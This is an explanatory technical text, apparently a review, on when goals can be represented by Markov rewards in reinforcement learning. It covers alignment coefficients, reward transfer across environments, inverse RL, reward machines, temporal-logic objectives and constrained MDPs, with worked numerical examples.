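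In the paper's example, a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash is therefore worth 4, more than staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. Their ranking matches the reward's on five of the six pairs of options, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without the gamble, the rankings would match on all three remaining pairs and the score would be 1.

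Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for an agent that had to find food and water on a small grid. They picked the reward that produced better behaviour 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the rankings. But the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so the study didn't test the coefficient with a real person's inconsistent judgements.

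*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used human judgements and a harder task. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of videos of a simulated lunar lander. Eleven practitioners then adjusted the eight weights in a reward function to match these preferences, six with the score and five without. Agents trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the second group's. The groups were tiny and the results varied widely. In the group without the score, the average and standard error were both 0.20, which implies that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did.

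Muslimani and colleagues also trained rewards directly on the 148 comparisons. Maximising a smooth version of the coefficient led to a landing rate of 70%, compared with 50% for the usual Bradley–Terry method, but the difference was not statistically significant. The simulator's standard reward led to a rate of 100%. Answers that strongly contradict the learned reward have little effect on training with the smooth version, which helps if those answers are mistakes but hurts if they reflect something missing from the reward.

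A perfect score doesn't guarantee the right reward. In Knox and colleagues' example, prizes of 11 and 9 are both consistent with every ranking of the three outcomes, so both get a coefficient of 1. The coefficient can detect a wrong trade-off only if the comparisons include gambles, or longer histories that serve the same purpose.

### Using an AI judge

A language model could answer the 140,000 questions for a world with 10,000 transitions far faster than Alice could, but its answers are useful only if they are consistent and match her goal.

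Counting cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, is an easy way to test a judge's consistency. But the count doesn't reveal whether the judge's underlying preferences are cyclical, because randomness also produces cycles. A judge that tosses a coin for every comparison produces a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three options. A judge with transitive preferences that makes independent errors in 10% of comparisons produces a cycle in 9% of them.

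Birnbaum and Schmidt's method of repeating questions can separate the two in people. A language model set to give its most probable answer may repeat the same mistake, so a tester also needs to swap the order of the options and reword the question. If the verdict changes, it depended on something other than the histories.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the answers can hide a real cycle in a judge's preferences. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. The best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair, so the rewards reflect none of the judge's preferences.

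Consistency also doesn't show that the judge has the right goal. A model that gives each history a fixed score and always picks the higher one will never produce a cycle, even if it scores politeness when Alice cares about spilled drinks. Alice can check for this by answering a sample of the questions herself, including some gambles, and comparing her answers with the model's. An AI judge can then extend her judgements to more cases, but any bias in her answers will also bias the check.

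## Does a reward built for one environment still work in another?

A reward that represents a goal in one environment can fail when the starting state, the discount or the effects of actions change. The linear program that Abel and colleagues use needs all three as inputs, because together they determine how often each policy visits each state.

Suppose Alice wants the robot with two shifts to clean as much as possible. She ranks cleaning on both shifts above cleaning on only one, no matter which, and cleaning on one above never cleaning. The robot starts in the morning and the discount is 0.5, so mornings count twice as much as evenings. A reward of 1 for cleaning in the morning, 2 for cleaning in the evening and 0 for inspecting therefore represents her ranking. The table shows the values of two policies if she keeps this reward but the environment changes.

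| Change | Clean only in the morning | Clean only in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| The robot starts in the evening | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| The discount is 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.47 |
| One morning in five leads to another morning | 1.43 | 1.14 |

Every change breaks the tie, but Alice's strict preferences survive because cleaning on both shifts is worth the sum of the two columns and never cleaning is worth 0. In general, the linear program leaves a margin between policies that Alice ranks strictly, so a small enough error in the transition probabilities won't reverse their order. Tied policies have equal values, so even a tiny error can break the tie.

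### One reward for several environments

Alice can look for one reward that works in several environments if they share the same states and actions. She puts the constraints for every environment into a single linear program. The unknown rewards are the same throughout, and only the expected visits differ between environments. Abel and colleagues prove that this method finds a common reward in polynomial time whenever one exists.

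However, even if a goal has a suitable reward in each environment, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. Abel and colleagues prove this with two environments that share a starting state and two other states, here called X and Y. Whatever the agent does at the start, it has an even chance of moving to X or Y. After that, in the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it between X and Y. In the second, the effects of the two actions are swapped.

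Alice accepts any policy that takes action 1 in X and action 2 in Y. Such a policy brings the agent to X in the first environment and to Y in the second, and keeps it there. If the reward depends only on the state, X must have the higher reward in the first environment and Y in the second, so no single reward works in both. The table gives the value of an acceptable policy for three rewards and a discount of 0.95.

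| Reward | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in X, −1 in Y | 18.05 | −18.05 |
| −1 in X, 1 in Y | −18.05 | 18.05 |
| 1 for action 1 in X and for action 2 in Y, otherwise 0 | 19 | 19 |

The last row shows that the counterexample depends on the reward ignoring actions. Rewarding the right state-action pairs makes the acceptable policies best in both environments. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and suspect that similar counterexamples exist for rewards that also depend on actions.

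The cleaning robot provides one. If it starts in the morning, the tie holds only if cleaning adds twice as much reward in the evening as in the morning, and if it starts in the evening, cleaning must add twice as much in the morning as in the evening. Both conditions hold only if cleaning adds no reward on either shift, which makes it no better than inspecting. So for each starting shift there is a reward that fits Alice's ranking, but no single reward fits it for both, even though the reward can depend on the action.

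Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit, but their theorem shows this only for some goals. If Alice's goal is a menu of allowed actions, for example, a reward that penalises every action not on the menu works whatever the transition probabilities are, as long as she ignores choices in states Bob never reaches.

### Preferences that don't mention the environment

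In the example with X and Y, the same list of policies leads to opposite outcomes in the two environments. If Alice wants the agent to be in X, she can reward it for being there, and it will find the right actions in either environment. Bowling and colleagues also define goals by outcomes, as preferences over histories, so a reward and discount that rank all lotteries correctly will also rank policies correctly in every environment with the same observations and actions.

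The drawback is that Alice must rank histories that may never occur. The robot has four possible transitions, one for each job on each shift, so there are 256 sequences of four transitions. If the shifts always alternate and the first is a morning, only 16 of these can happen. Completeness still requires Alice to have a preference between any two lotteries over all 256.

Alice may have no considered view about two mornings in a row, a history that is impossible in the robot's actual environment. If she guesses and calculates a discount from her answer, a poor guess can still distort the robot's goal in that environment. If she calculates the discount from a possible history instead, she is relying on the axioms to predict what she would want if mornings could repeat.

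### Reward changes that are safe in every environment

A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can still make some changes to a reward without changing which policies are best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that potential-based shaping is one such change. It gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, as in the marathon example.

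Suppose an agent can reach a goal by a short route of two moves or a long route of three. The first move on the long route takes the agent to a bridge. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and the discount is 0.9, so the short route is worth 0.9 and the long route 0.81. The designer gives the bridge a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0.

Moving onto the bridge adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Leaving it adds −5 one step later, which is worth −4.5 after discounting. The two additions cancel, so the long route is still worth 0.81. If the designer had added only the bonus for reaching the bridge, the long route would have been worth 5.31, and the agent would have preferred it.

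The cancellation happens wherever the agent goes next. If it stays on the bridge forever, each step adds 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and these penalties have a discounted sum of −5, the same as the penalty for leaving at once.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, except changing the unit of reward, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer must know more about the environment to use those changes safely.

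The shaping formula must use the agent's discount. If the designer calculates the additions with a discount of 0.9 but the agent uses 0.5, the bonus for reaching the bridge is still 4.5, but the penalty for leaving it is only −2.5 when discounted to the start. The long route is then worth 0.25 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 2.25, and the short one is worth 0.5.

The additions must also depend on the state the agent reaches. The linear program's rewards depend only on the state and action, so its table might add 4.5 for heading towards the bridge. If the bridge closes and that action leaves the agent at the start, the correct shaping addition is zero, because the start has a potential of 0. But the table still gives 4.5, so the agent does best by trying to cross forever. Two tables can therefore give the same ranking of all policies in one environment and very different rankings in another.

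### What one environment can't reveal

The same ambiguity affects inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a person's reward from their behaviour. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that works for the same person on many tasks. Each task adds a known reward to the person's unknown reward for each state. For example, a self-driving car might get a known reward for parking, while the person also cares about not boxing in other cars.

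Amin and colleagues prove that two candidates for the person's reward produce the same best policies in every task only if they differ by a constant. Because the tasks never end, adding a constant doesn't change which policies are best. If the candidates differ in any other way, adding a task reward that cancels the second candidate makes all policies equally good under that candidate. Under the first, some state is still better than another, so a choice between those two states reveals the difference.

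An agent that can choose its own tasks can find the person's reward by bisection. Amin and colleagues set the reward of one reference state to zero and let the person choose, from any other state, to stay there or move permanently to the reference state. Suppose the unknown reward for a state is 0.3. With no added reward, the person stays, so the reward is at least 0. With −0.5 added to the state's reward, the person leaves, so the unknown reward is at most 0.5. With −0.25 added instead, the person stays, so the unknown reward is between 0.25 and 0.5.

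Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine every state's reward to within 0.01, however many states there are. This version changes only the added rewards, but Amin and colleagues note that a similar method works by changing only the environment.

Real agents rarely choose their tasks, so in a second version the tasks arrive in any order, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only when the agent's policy falls short by more than a set tolerance. The agent keeps track of a region of possible rewards that includes the true one, and acts according to the reward at the region's centre. Each mistake rules out about half of the region.

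With ten states and a tolerance of 0.1, the agent provably makes at most about 860 mistakes. This is far more than seven, but this limit holds even if an adversary picks the tasks. The agent may never learn the person's full reward, because if the same task keeps returning, it can copy the first demonstration.

### How different the environments must be

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) assumes that people choose partly at random but favour better actions in a known way. It proves that complete knowledge of someone's behaviour in two environments that are different enough determines the reward up to a constant. Behaviour under two different discount factors can do the same in a single environment.

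However, the discounts have to be correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines two experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discounts. For every pair of discounts it tried in a toy environment, the study found a reward that explained the experts' behaviour, but about 40% of these rewards had large errors on new tasks.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that two environments can meet the formal condition for identifying a reward and still be useless for identifying it in practice. In the paper's example, an expert wants to be in one of two states. Actions have no effect in the first environment and almost none in the second, so the expert behaves nearly at random in both.

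The tiny effect in the second environment would reveal the reward if we knew the expert's policies perfectly, but a finite set of demonstrations barely distinguishes the true reward from its exact opposite. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the good state, an agent trained on the opposite reward will usually leave it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how much the transition probabilities differ. The method can tolerate more error in the data when this difference is larger.

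### Choosing environments to teach in

A teacher who already knows the right reward can choose environments that reveal it efficiently. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to a goal or contact with lava. The learner knows the features and must infer their weights. Each piece of feedback rules out some of the possible weights.

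Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to determine weights that a second environment would reveal. For example, if a building has carpet everywhere, no comparison between unending routes can show whether Alice minds the robot being on carpet, but a comparison in a building with some bare floor can. Among the 200 small grids they sampled, some left only a narrow range of possible weights and others left a wide one.

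The teaching algorithm first lists every distinct constraint that feedback in the training environments could place on the weights. This feedback can be demonstrations, comparisons between trajectories, corrections or emergency stops. The algorithm then repeatedly selects the environment that adds the most uncovered constraints, until all are covered. It selects individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

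Larian and colleagues evaluated the algorithm using 50 six-by-six grids and 50 layouts with lava, keeping ten of each for testing. They compared it with the same amount of randomly chosen feedback, and repeated the experiment ten times. On the test grids, agents trained on the algorithm's rewards performed as well as agents trained on the true reward, with every type of feedback. On the lava layouts, they did almost as well. The random feedback gave worse results in both settings, although it used slightly more environments. With demonstrations, the algorithm needed an average of 4.3 grids or 5.5 lava layouts.

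Emergency stops were less reliable than those averages suggest. In one set of 50 lava layouts that Larian and colleagues mapped individually, emergency stops left an average loss of 0.188 compared with the best policy, while the other three types of feedback left no loss.

These results show that a few well-chosen environments can convey a known reward, at least in small simulated worlds. The experiments didn't test whether a designer can discover the right reward this way, because the simulated teacher already knew the true weights and made no mistakes. The learner also had the right list of features from the start. If Alice cares about something that isn't on the list, more environments won't let the learner represent it.

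## Which goals fail because the past matters?

Some goals have no suitable reward in any environment unless the state records what has already happened. Examples are always moving in the same direction, ringing a bell exactly once, and doing a different job on each shift. These goals are easy to state and check, but all three violate temporal indifference, so no Markov reward and discount can represent them.

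### How the past reverses a preference

Temporal indifference requires each step to multiply the strength of Alice's preference between any two futures by a fixed factor. Even if that factor could be any non-negative number, the step could never reverse her preference.

Suppose a robot either rings a bell or waits at each step. Alice gives a history a utility of 1 if it contains exactly one ring, and 0 otherwise, so she prefers one ring to one wait by 1. If the robot waits first, her preference stays the same, because waiting and then ringing is worth 1 and waiting twice is worth 0. If the robot rings first, her preference reverses, because ringing twice is worth 0 and ringing and then waiting is worth 1. The factor for ringing would therefore have to be −1.

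Even with a negative discount, a reward function couldn't express this goal. With a reward of 1 and a discount of −1 for ringing, one ring is worth 1, two are worth 1 − 1 = 0, and three are worth 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. These values represent the goal of ringing an odd number of times instead.

The goal of always moving in the same direction fails whatever Alice thinks of the individual moves. After a move north, she prefers moving north again to moving east, and after a move east, she prefers east to north. If she prefers one of these moves on its own, one of the two pasts reverses that preference. If she is indifferent between them, both pasts create a preference, which multiplying by a factor cannot do because the difference starts at zero.

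The goal of doing a different job on each shift fails for the same reason. The proof by Bowling and colleagues covers only one of the two possible mornings, which isn't quite enough, because Alice might prefer the same evening job whatever the robot did in the morning.

Tasks with ordered steps often fail because the preferred action depends on what happened earlier. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must visit a coffee machine and then an office. Entering the office is worth 1 after a visit to the coffee machine, but otherwise no more than staying in the corridor.

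### Adding up two people's aims

Two goals can each satisfy all five axioms while their sum violates temporal indifference. Suppose Alice has a discount of 0.9 per step and Carol has one of 0.5. A robot whose goal is to maximise the sum of their utilities can produce a gain of 1 for Alice or 2 for Carol.

| Steps of waiting first | Gain of 1 for Alice | Gain of 2 for Carol |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
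| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.5 |

Carol's gain is worth more at first, but Alice's is worth more after two steps. The first wait reduces Carol's lead from 1 to 0.1, which implies a discount of 0.1. The second wait turns that lead into a deficit of 0.31, which implies a discount of −3.1 for the same transition.

Pitis, Bailey and Ba, in *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*, derive a general impossibility result from three conditions. The combined preferences must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, be indifferent between two options whenever every individual objective is, and be dynamically consistent, which means that the agent doesn't change its ranking of plans merely because time has passed. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, develops the result further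 and concludes that no Markov reward can meet these conditions when combining Markov objectives whose discounts may differ.

The first two conditions make the combined utility a weighted sum, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. To stay consistent, the robot must multiply each person's weight by that person's own discount at every step. In the example, Alice's weight relative to Carol's grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 per step. A Markov reward can't reflect this change because it must use the same weights whenever the robot sees the same thing.

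A robot that resets the weights every day will procrastinate. Suppose Alice gains from work and Carol from play. The robot plays today and plans to work in two days, because it values work on that day at 0.81 and play at 0.5. But when that day comes, it values work at 1 and play at 2, so it plays again. Pitis and colleagues link their result to procrastination in people.

Pitis fixes the problem by adding one parameter per objective. In the example, the robot can store each person's current weight, which after two steps is 0.81 for Alice and 0.25 for Carol. However, this consistency disadvantages Carol. After ten steps, a gain for Alice counts 357 times as much as an equal gain for Carol, only because Carol was less patient at the start.

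Hyperbolic discounting causes the same kind of reversal with only one person. A common version divides the value of a reward n steps away by 1 + n. Under this rule, a reward of 2 now beats a reward of 3 one step later, by 2 to 1.5. If both are two steps further away, the larger reward wins, by 0.75 to 0.67. Averaging the ordinary weights γⁿ over all discounts between 0 and 1 gives exactly 1/(1 + n), so a hyperbolic discounter ranks plans as a large group of people with different discounts would if they added up their utilities.

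If Alice measures every delay from a fixed date, adding a step counter to the state solves the problem. If she always measures from the present, her ranking of two plans can change as time passes, so she has no single stable goal for a reward to represent.

### Putting the past into the state

The usual fix is to include the relevant part of the past in the state. If the robot's evening observation includes its morning job, a Markov reward can distinguish a change of job from a repeat. Bowling and colleagues report that *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves this example with a simple procedure for constructing states.

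The agent doesn't always need to see this record. A robot that always cleans in the morning and inspects in the evening can do so without remembering anything, so only the reward calculation needs the record.

To ring the bell exactly once, the robot needs the memory too. If it can't tell whether it has already rung the bell, its only deterministic policies are to ring at every step or never to ring. It could ring at random, but over ten steps even the best fixed probability, one in ten at each step, produces exactly one ring only 39% of the time.

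### A reward machine for ringing the bell once

A reward machine is a finite automaton that tracks relevant past events and determines the reward. The designer chooses the machine states, a starting state, a rule for how events change the state, and a reward for each change. The goal of ringing exactly once needs three machine states, starting with "not rung".

| Machine state | If the robot rings | If the robot waits |
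|---|---|---|
| Not rung | Move to "rung once", reward 1 | Stay, reward 0 |
| Rung once | Move to "rung too often", reward −1 | Stay, reward 0 |
| Rung too often | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |

The total reward is 0 if the robot never rings, 1 if it rings once, and 1 − 1 = 0 if it rings more than once. A reward based on the whole history would give the same totals, but the machine stores only which of these three cases applies.

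The totals are correct only without discounting. With a discount of 0.9, a robot that rings on its first and eleventh steps gets 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. A robot that rings only on its eighth step gets 0.9⁷ = 0.48, so a failure scores higher than a success. Alice can avoid this by setting the discount to 1. If every run has the same length, she can instead give a single reward at the end when the machine is in the state "rung once".

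To train the robot, Alice pairs every environment state with every machine state, giving combined states such as "in the kitchen, rung once". The reward is Markov in these combined states, so standard learning algorithms can use it. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that she doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. The training program runs the machine alongside the environment and updates it after every real step.

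The machine can also speed up learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) describes an existing method, QRM, that keeps a separate table of action values for each machine state. After each real step, QRM updates every table, using the machine's rules to work out what the reward would have been in the other machine states. The robot can therefore learn from a single ring that a first ring gives a reward of 1 and a second gives −1.

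### Finding out what to remember

Alice can build this small machine because she knows that only the number of rings matters, and that two rings are as bad as three. For the goal of always moving in the same direction on a grid, she needs six machine states: one for the start, one for each of the four directions, and one for failure.

The number of combined states can grow very quickly. If the robot must ring each of ten bells exactly once, the machine needs 2¹⁰ states to record which bells have rung, plus one for failure, or 1,025. In a building with 100 rooms, that gives up to 102,500 combined states. Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, warn that encoding past events in the state is prone to this kind of growth.

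Some goals need more states than any finite machine has. For example, if the robot must ring two bells equally often over runs of any length, it has to track the difference between the two counts, which can grow without limit. The weights for Alice and Carol also keep taking new values, although two numbers are enough to store them.

The linear program can show that the state is missing information, but not what that information is. When the designer specifies the reward in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, the algorithm in *Rewarding Behaviors* works out the necessary memory automatically. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) tries to learn that memory from data, without a predefined list of events.

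Ordinary reward machines also need a labelling function, which identifies the events that have just happened. Someone has to write this function for each environment and task. Krug and Neider remove the need for it by having the machine test the raw observations. For example, the machine might change state when the robot's x-coordinate is at least 2 and less than 3.

Their algorithm, LSRM, can also learn the machine. It starts with a single-state machine and trains the agent on it. Whenever the machine's reward differs from the environment's, LSRM saves the trajectory as a counterexample. A constraint solver then searches for a machine that reproduces all the saved rewards, trying one state first, then two, and so on. Training restarts with the new machine. The user can supply the exact tests or just a template, such as an interval whose limits the solver finds.

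Krug and Neider tested their methods in discrete and continuous environments. The methods outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning baselines and matched existing reward machine methods, which need labels. Krug and Neider also proved that the learned machine eventually gives the right rewards if the user supplies suitable tests and every possible sequence of states keeps occurring. When neural networks estimate the action values, the agent may still not converge to the best policy.

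Errors in event detection cause a further difficulty, because the machine carries each mistake forward. If a sensor falsely reports a ring on 2% of silent steps, there is a 64% chance of at least one false report in 50 silent steps, which would put the machine in the wrong state from then on.

Parac and colleagues address this problem with Prob-IRM, which estimates the probability of each event instead of treating the sensor's readings as certain. It uses these estimates to track which state the machine is probably in. When learning a machine, it gives the most weight to the histories with the least uncertainty, and it learns a new machine when a run no longer seems to fit the current one. In tests with several levels of noise, Prob-IRM performed about as well as methods that used handwritten machines and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network as their memory.

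Even with these results, Alice still needs to specify the goal by providing a way to judge whole runs. Krug and Neider assume that the environment already gives the right rewards, while Parac and colleagues assume that it signals success and failure. Learning a machine helps most when success is easy to recognise but it isn't obvious which past events matter.

### Goals written in temporal logic

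Alice can also write her goal as a formula and have a program compute what to remember. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines simple statements about the current state with operators such as G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until). The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

| Goal | Formula |
|---|---|
| Always avoid the fire | G ¬fire |
| Eventually reach the goal | F goal |
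| Visit the charger again and again | G F charger |
| Ring exactly once | ¬ring U (ring ∧ X G ¬ring) |

The last formula requires exactly one ring. Every infinite run either satisfies a formula or violates it, and a policy's value is the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

Alur and colleagues describe the usual way of turning such a formula into a reward:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it.
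2. Combine the automaton's states with the environment's states.
3. Assign rewards to the combined transitions, so that high total or average reward corresponds roughly to acceptance.
4. Train the agent with a standard algorithm such as Q-learning.

For "ring exactly once", the automaton can use the same three states as the reward machine. For "visit the charger again and again", it enters a marked state on every visit and accepts a run if this happens infinitely often. The third step is the difficult one because the rewards have to capture a condition that no finite part of a run can settle.

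Brindise and colleagues note that the first step, building the automaton, can also take a lot of computation, and that practical examples usually involve simple tasks. They propose tracking each part of a formula separately, as true, false or still open. If an agent needs two keys and has found one, the requirement for that key is true, while the requirement for the other key and the formula as a whole are still open. They suggest using this record to reward progress and to find different ways of completing a task. They illustrate the framework with simple examples and leave extensive experiments to later work.

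### Why discounting distorts "eventually"

Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine with a fixed discount below 1 works for "eventually reach the goal" in every environment. Suppose a robot can either take a gamble that reaches the goal immediately half the time and otherwise leaves it stuck forever, or keep trying a door that opens with a small probability on each attempt. The door is better because it is certain to open eventually. The table gives the values of the two policies when reaching the goal earns a reward of 1.

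| Discount | Chance that the door opens on each attempt | Value of the gamble | Value of the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.9999 | 0.00001 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Raising the discount factor helps with a particular door, but the problem returns with a stickier one. More memory doesn't help either, because the proof also covers rewards that depend on the whole history. The goal "always avoid the fire" has the same problem.

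With a discount of 1, the value of a policy over n steps is the probability that it reaches the goal by step n, so the door has a higher value than the gamble once n is large enough. But if two policies are both certain to succeed, this reward can give the faster one a higher value, even though they are equally good under the formula.

Using the average reward per step removes this preference for speed. Alur and colleagues use a machine that gives 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 on every step afterwards. The long-run average then equals the probability of reaching the goal. For "always avoid the fire", the machine gives 1 on every step until the agent enters the fire and 0 from then on.

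Visiting the charger again and again is harder to reward. A robot that visits once every million steps satisfies the formula as fully as one that visits every other step. If each visit earns a reward of 1, the first robot averages almost zero. The machine could instead give 1 on each of the thousand steps after a visit, but the first robot would still average only about 0.001. A policy that visits often but has a 10% risk of getting stuck would average about 0.9, even though it is less likely to satisfy the formula.

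Alur and colleagues proved that every finite machine has this weakness if it sees only event labels and must work in all environments. They left open whether a machine designed for particular states and actions could do better. In 2024, Le and colleagues showed that it could, by translating temporal logic goals into reward machines with average reward. Brindise and colleagues describe the resulting guarantee as asymptotic, which means it concerns what happens as training continues without limit.

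### Learning these goals from experience

Even when a suitable reward exists, the agent may not be able to tell when it has learned enough. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when an algorithm can be guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability. They allow the number of samples it needs to depend on the required accuracy and confidence, the formula, and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

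They proved that such an algorithm exists only for formulas that can always be decided within some fixed number of steps. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" qualifies, but "eventually reach the goal" and "always avoid the fire" don't. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm can give this kind of guarantee for "eventually reach" or "always avoid" goals.

The proof uses two environments that look the same until a rare event happens. In one, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. In the other, the actions are swapped. Until the agent sees one of these rare transitions, it can only guess which action leads to the goal.

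For a 90% chance of choosing correctly in both environments, the agent needs at least 16 samples if p is 0.1, 161 if it is 0.01 and 1,609 if it is 0.001. Since p could be smaller still, no fixed number of samples is always enough. Yang and colleagues also tested existing learning algorithms, which needed more samples as p got smaller.

Discounted rewards avoid this difficulty because events far enough in the future have almost no effect on the total. For the same reason, they can favour the gamble over the sticky door. The result by Le and colleagues doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because an agent can approach the best policy over unlimited training without ever being able to guarantee that it is close.

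Knowing more about the environment can restore a guarantee. For example, if Alice knows that p is at least 0.01, 300 attempts give the agent at least a 95% chance of seeing one of the informative transitions. Yang and colleagues also suggest reporting the best accuracy that the available samples can support, although in the worst case this gives no useful information about performance.

Alice can instead add a deadline, which makes the goal learnable in any environment but also changes the goal. If the deadline is 1,000 steps and the door opens with probability 0.001 on each attempt, the robot has a 63% chance of getting through in time, so trying the door is still better than taking the gamble. If the probability is 0.0001, the chance is only 10%, and the gamble is better. The robot must also track the time left, which can multiply the number of combined states by 1,000.

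## Which goals cannot be put on a single scale?

A reward that depends on the past can express a goal that violates only temporal indifference. But if a goal violates completeness, transitivity, independence or continuity, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rules out any utility function over histories, so no reward can reproduce Alice's ranking of lotteries, even one that depends on the whole past. Some ordinary goals violate at least one of these four axioms, including limits on average harm, absolute safety priorities and majority decisions.

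### A limit on average harm

Suppose Alice's robot can do three jobs, X, Y and Z. She wants as much pay as possible, as long as the average safety score is at least zero. She prefers any option that meets this limit to any option that doesn't.

| Option | Average pay | Average safety | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −1 | No |
| Y | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Z | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| X or Z with equal chances | 5 | 0 | Yes |
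| Y or Z with equal chances | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Alice prefers Y to X, but when each is mixed with Z in the same proportions, she prefers the mixture that contains X. This reversal violates independence, and no utility function can represent it, because any utility function that ranks Y above X also ranks the mixture with Y above the mixture with X.

The goal also violates continuity. Alice ranks the equal mixture of X and Z above Y, and Y above X. Any extra chance of X takes that mixture below the safety limit, and so below Y. There is therefore no break-even probability. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with limits can violate both axioms.

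Rewarding the robot for pay plus λ times safety cannot replace the limit, because no weight λ makes the robot prefer the best mixture of X and Y to both always doing X and always doing Y. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) calls the belief that a weight can replace the limit the scalarization fallacy. The best the robot can do within the limit is to choose X and Y equally often, for an average pay of 6. With λ = 4, X and Y are both worth 6, so this mixture is optimal, but so are always doing X, which breaks the limit, and always doing Y, which pays only 2. With a smaller weight the robot always does X, and with a larger one it always does Y.

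Szepesvári gives another example, in which the best policy also depends on where the agent is likely to start. An agent that starts on the right scores 1 on reward and 1 on safety. An agent that starts on the left can stay there and score 0 on both, or cross over and score 1 on reward and −1 on safety. Only the first step counts, and average safety must be at least zero.

| Chance of starting on the left | Best chance of crossing |
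|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 |
| 0.75 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 |

An agent on the left has the same options in every row, but its best behaviour differs from row to row because starts on the right add safety that offsets the safety lost in crossings. This never happens with an ordinary reward, because some deterministic policy is best from every start.

### Solving problems with limits

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, a linear program can find the best policy within the limits. Unlike Abel and colleagues' program, it takes the rewards as given and solves for the expected discounted visits.

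The solution usually involves some randomness, although with n limits the agent never needs to randomise in more than n states. Szepesvári notes that randomness can be hard to justify to customers or to reproduce when something goes wrong. Requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder. Eugene Feinberg proved that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard.

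The proof encodes the problem of finding a round trip that visits every city exactly once. An agent travels between cities and earns 1 whenever it leaves home, with rewards discounted by 1/2 each step. With three cities, a full tour is worth 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + … = 8/7. A shorter loop is worth more, and a trip that never returns home is worth only 1. Setting both the upper and lower limits on the value to 8/7 therefore allows only full tours.

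An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can learn by adjusting the weight and the policy together. The weight on safety rises while the robot is breaking the limit and falls while it is within the limit. Szepesvári argues that the weight must adapt much faster than the policy. In a small simulation, the policy settled down when the weight adapted faster, but it kept swinging between extremes when the speeds were reversed, as they were in most published methods.

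Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is restrictive for problems with limits like these, but that methods for maximising a single reward are still useful as parts of the solution.

### Does the limit make Alice change her mind?

Defenders of scalar reward can reply that goals like this are inconsistent over time. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot must do Z or may choose between X and Y. Before the toss, the best plan is to do X if allowed, which averages 5 in pay and 0 in safety. But if the toss gives the robot the choice, doing X means a safety of −1. If Alice then applies the same limit to what remains, she rejects the plan she preferred before the toss, although nothing unexpected has happened.

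Completeness and transitivity don't prevent such reversals. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) constructs a ranking that satisfies both axioms but leaves the agent without an optimal policy. Under this ranking, using a certain action less often is better at the start, but using it more often is better after one particular first step, so no policy is best at both points.

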